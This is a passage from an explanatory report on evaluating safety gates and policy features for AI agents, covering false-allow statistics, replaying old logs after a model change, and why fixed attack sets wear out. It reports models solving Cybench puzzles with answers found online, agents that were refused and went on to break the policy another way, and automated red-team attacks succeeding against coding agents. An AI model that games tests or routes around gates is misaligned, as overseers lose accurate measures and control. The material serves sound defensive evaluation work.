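- large numbers of weak documents
- contradictory documents
- requests to apply an older version of the policy
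- a risky action carried out through a different tool

The feature made the right decision in 98.88% of cases and allowed nothing it should have reviewed or denied. A conventional system based on users' roles let through 71% of the attacks it should have stopped, and one based on attributes of the user and the request let through 86%. Neither conventional system could represent evidence or review, so both were bound to do badly on cases built around them.

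The 95% interval for accuracy, 98.76% to 98.99%, comes from the variation between the 30 seeds. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did not treat the 60,000 cases as independent draws from real use, because one program generated them all and each seed has its own fitted model for scoring evidence. Pooling the cases would have made the interval about a quarter narrower. Counting seeds rather than cases matters more for the result of zero false allows. If all 60,000 cases had been forbidden actions, treating them as independent would put the upper limit on the false-allow rate at 0.005%. Counted by seed, the same result is compatible with up to 9.5% of further seeds containing at least one false allow.

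The researchers also removed six controls one at a time. Without the evidence check, 57% of the attacks succeeded. Removing the rule that prohibitions override permissions let no attacks through, but raised false allows to 21% of all cases. Removing human review or the check on policy versions also raised false allows without letting any attacks through. The loss of any of these three controls was therefore detectable only in the rest of the test set, not in the seven attack families.

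Cases from the developers' own program can show that the code does what its designers intended and that the design handles the attacks they listed, but not that it would resist an outside attacker. A new seed produces new combinations of those attacks, but only ones the generator can express. The program that supplied the correct answers also used the same ideas about evidence and review as the feature. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues accept that the results describe behaviour on this benchmark, and they list independent security testing among the requirements for real use.

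In a smaller test, two outside reviewers judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law without seeing the feature's decisions or the developers' provisional answers. They agreed with each other on all 150 and with the developers on 120. In the other 30, the developers had expected a review, but both reviewers would have allowed the action. The feature matched the reviewers' answers in 80% of the scenarios. It made no false allows, but with only 70 scenarios that called for review or denial, the upper confidence limit on the false-allow rate is 4.2%. It sent 30 of the 80 permitted actions to review, which is a false-block rate of 37.5% if a review counts as a block. The developers' answers would have scored those 30 decisions as correct.

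### When the two parties disagree

If the developer reports no false allows and an outside team reports some, the cause may be a difference in version or environment, chance, a faulty test, or a real fault in the feature.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different version or environment | Compare the frozen versions and settings, then run one team's copy in the other's environment | The discrepancy disappears or moves with the copy or the environment |
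| Chance | Both teams repeat the same number of live runs | The gap is no larger than random variation would often produce |
| Faulty test | Read the trace, recheck the expected result against the requirement, and run the test with the feature off | The recorded verdict does not match what happened or what the requirement demands |
| Real fault | Send the recorded tool call through a clean installation of the agreed version | The forbidden action goes through again |

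Comparing versions takes little work, so it should come first. The comparison has to cover what ran, not just the labels. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan found an error in evaluations for its earlier safety reports. The model had been able to reason first in runs labelled "without thinking" because a default setting had changed. In one of the newer tests, safety classifiers passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A second team without those classifiers would have tested a different mixture of models under the same name.

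Chance can explain a difference between the teams' results only if something in the system varies. If a fixed policy gives two different decisions on identical recorded inputs, the teams can look for a difference in version or environment without a statistical test. For live runs, they can use Fisher's exact test, which keeps the total number of failures fixed and calculates how often a random division between the teams would be at least as uneven as the observed one. If the developer sees one successful attack in 100 runs and the outsiders see three in 100, that probability is 62%, so the results are compatible. If the outsiders see eight, it is 3.5%, and the teams should look for a cause other than chance.

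*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail. This verdict would suit many of these disagreements, because two small samples can show no significant difference even when the true rates differ.

A faulty test can produce a false pass as easily as a false failure. CAISI examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles for AI agents, and found four cases in which a model had solved a puzzle by using an answer from the internet, three involving OpenAI's GPT-5 and one involving OpenAI's o3. Judged by score alone, these would have looked like evidence of skill. The expected result can also be wrong, as the reviewers' 30 disagreements with VeriWeave's developers suggest. The requirement's owner then has to decide what the result should be.

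Once these checks have confirmed a forbidden action, a single reproduced false allow disproves the claim that the feature always enforces a requirement such as "no external recipients". This is true whatever the rates are, even if the developer's thousand clean runs were all genuine.

### What ends a result's validity

A fixed policy's decision on a saved tool call remains valid while the policy, the recorded input and any outside components stay the same. Results from live agents become invalid more easily. Zhao and colleagues measured how much can be learned about a changed agent from old logs. They used a coding agent and a second model that scored the agent's tool calls for risk. A gate, the part of the governance feature that acts on the score, then ran or blocked each call.

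The original model reproduced all 99 recorded sessions when given their inputs and random seeds, but a new model given the same inputs and seeds reproduced none. The old logs were therefore useless for predicting what the agent would do with the new model, which needed its own runs from the first step.

Old logs were much more useful for a stricter gate that ends the session when it blocks a call. In the coding environment, the logs predicted policy violations in 3.9% of sessions, and live runs had 3.0%. They were less useful for a gate that refuses a call and lets the agent try again, because the logs came from an agent that nobody had ever refused. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates:

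| Method | Violations, lenient gate | Violations, strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Range that the logs alone allow | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treating each refusal as the end of the session | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Rerunning the blocked sessions from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The approval rule required the rate to be no more than 25%. Testers who treated each refusal as the end of a session would have approved the lenient gate, which failed in live runs because some refused agents went on to break the policy in another way. Rerunning only the blocked sessions led to the right decision on both gates and took half as many agent calls as an adequate live test. This method requires testers to save the agent's working files and context before each risky step. The experiments used one family of models, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight, so a scheming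 or hijacked agent could depart further from the logged behaviour.

Even describing the gate in the prompt changed the result. With that description, the agent gave up on 181 of 400 sessions, more than predicted from the logs. The following table applies these findings to the email agent.

| Change | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The policy's decisions on saved calls | All live tests of permitted work and attacks, plus a search for new attacks |
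| New tool | Decisions on calls to the old tools, if the policy is unchanged | Every forbidden action attempted through the new tool, and sequences that combine it with old ones |
| New policy | Saved calls as test inputs | All saved calls, then live runs of sessions in which a decision changed |
| New prompt | The policy's decisions on saved calls | Live tests of both kinds, including requests that do not state the limits |
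| Newly published attack | The positive tests and the results for older attacks | The attack and several variants, with the feature on and off |

In Anthropic's report, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 5 of the 40 coding scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in 18, with the detectors on and the models allowed to reason first. A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 could not assume that its old adversarial results still applied.

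Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend listing, before a new policy is activated, every saved case that it would newly allow, review or deny. They also distinguish re-execution, which runs saved inputs through the current software, from historical replay, which reconstructs an old decision under the policy in force at the time. Successfully replaying last year's decision confirms that the record is accurate, but only re-execution can show whether the current version would pass.

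A newly published attack can invalidate a result even when the company has changed nothing. The old attacks still fail, but the agent no longer resists every known attack. CAISI found that some attacks work across many models, so a successful attack on another company's agent is reason enough to retest.

Retesting everything after every change can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-percentage-point drop in a pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 a run, that is $25,000 to $75,000 for each change. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of runs by 78%. Replaying saved calls costs almost nothing, so a company can also do that after every change and run the full set of live tests only when the model, a tool or a prompt changes. A few scheduled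 live tests would help catch unannounced updates to a hosted model.

### Why fixed test sets wear out

Repeating the same tests is the right way to compare two versions, but the tests lose value as evidence once developers have used them to make repairs. Suppose a policy blocks email to outside domains by listing them, and the test set contains 50 of them. The developer reruns the tests, adding to the list any domain that gets through, until all 50 are blocked. The formula would then give a limit of 5.8%, although the policy would still allow email to almost every other outside domain. The formula fails because the developer chose the policy to fit the sample.

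The same thing happens less visibly when a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the best-scoring one, even without reading any of the test cases. Microsoft advises developers to test outside the cases they used to design a control, and describes the 120 coercion cases in its bank demonstration as unseen. The 4.1% limit for its authorisation rule holds only if the rule's developers did not fit it to the 72 prompts.

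Fixed sets of attacks have another weakness because attackers adapt. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks collected from competitions, Anthropic reports that the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. The order reversed against Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had learned from the test scenarios themselves. Without the special detectors, 9.3% of its attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1 and 2.7% on Opus 5. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the benchmark also covers agents that operate a screen or other tools, while the automated attacker's figures are for coding alone. Still, someone who chose between the models by benchmark score could have picked the one that is easier to attack in their own setting.

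Anthropic notes that the automated attacker had advantages most real attackers lack, since it trained on the exact scenarios and could make 200 attempts without anyone noticing. But Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

An outside tester can make a test useful for longer by keeping some cases secret and giving the developer only total scores. When the developer needs to see a failed case to repair the fault, that case joins the regression tests, which check that old faults have not returned, and the tester writes a new secret case to replace it. Gray Swan similarly updates its benchmark after new competitions, and Anthropic's latest report adds 670 attacks. The report leaves out some older models that recent competitions had targeted, because attacks designed for those models would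 have made them look worse than models that had not been targeted in the same way.
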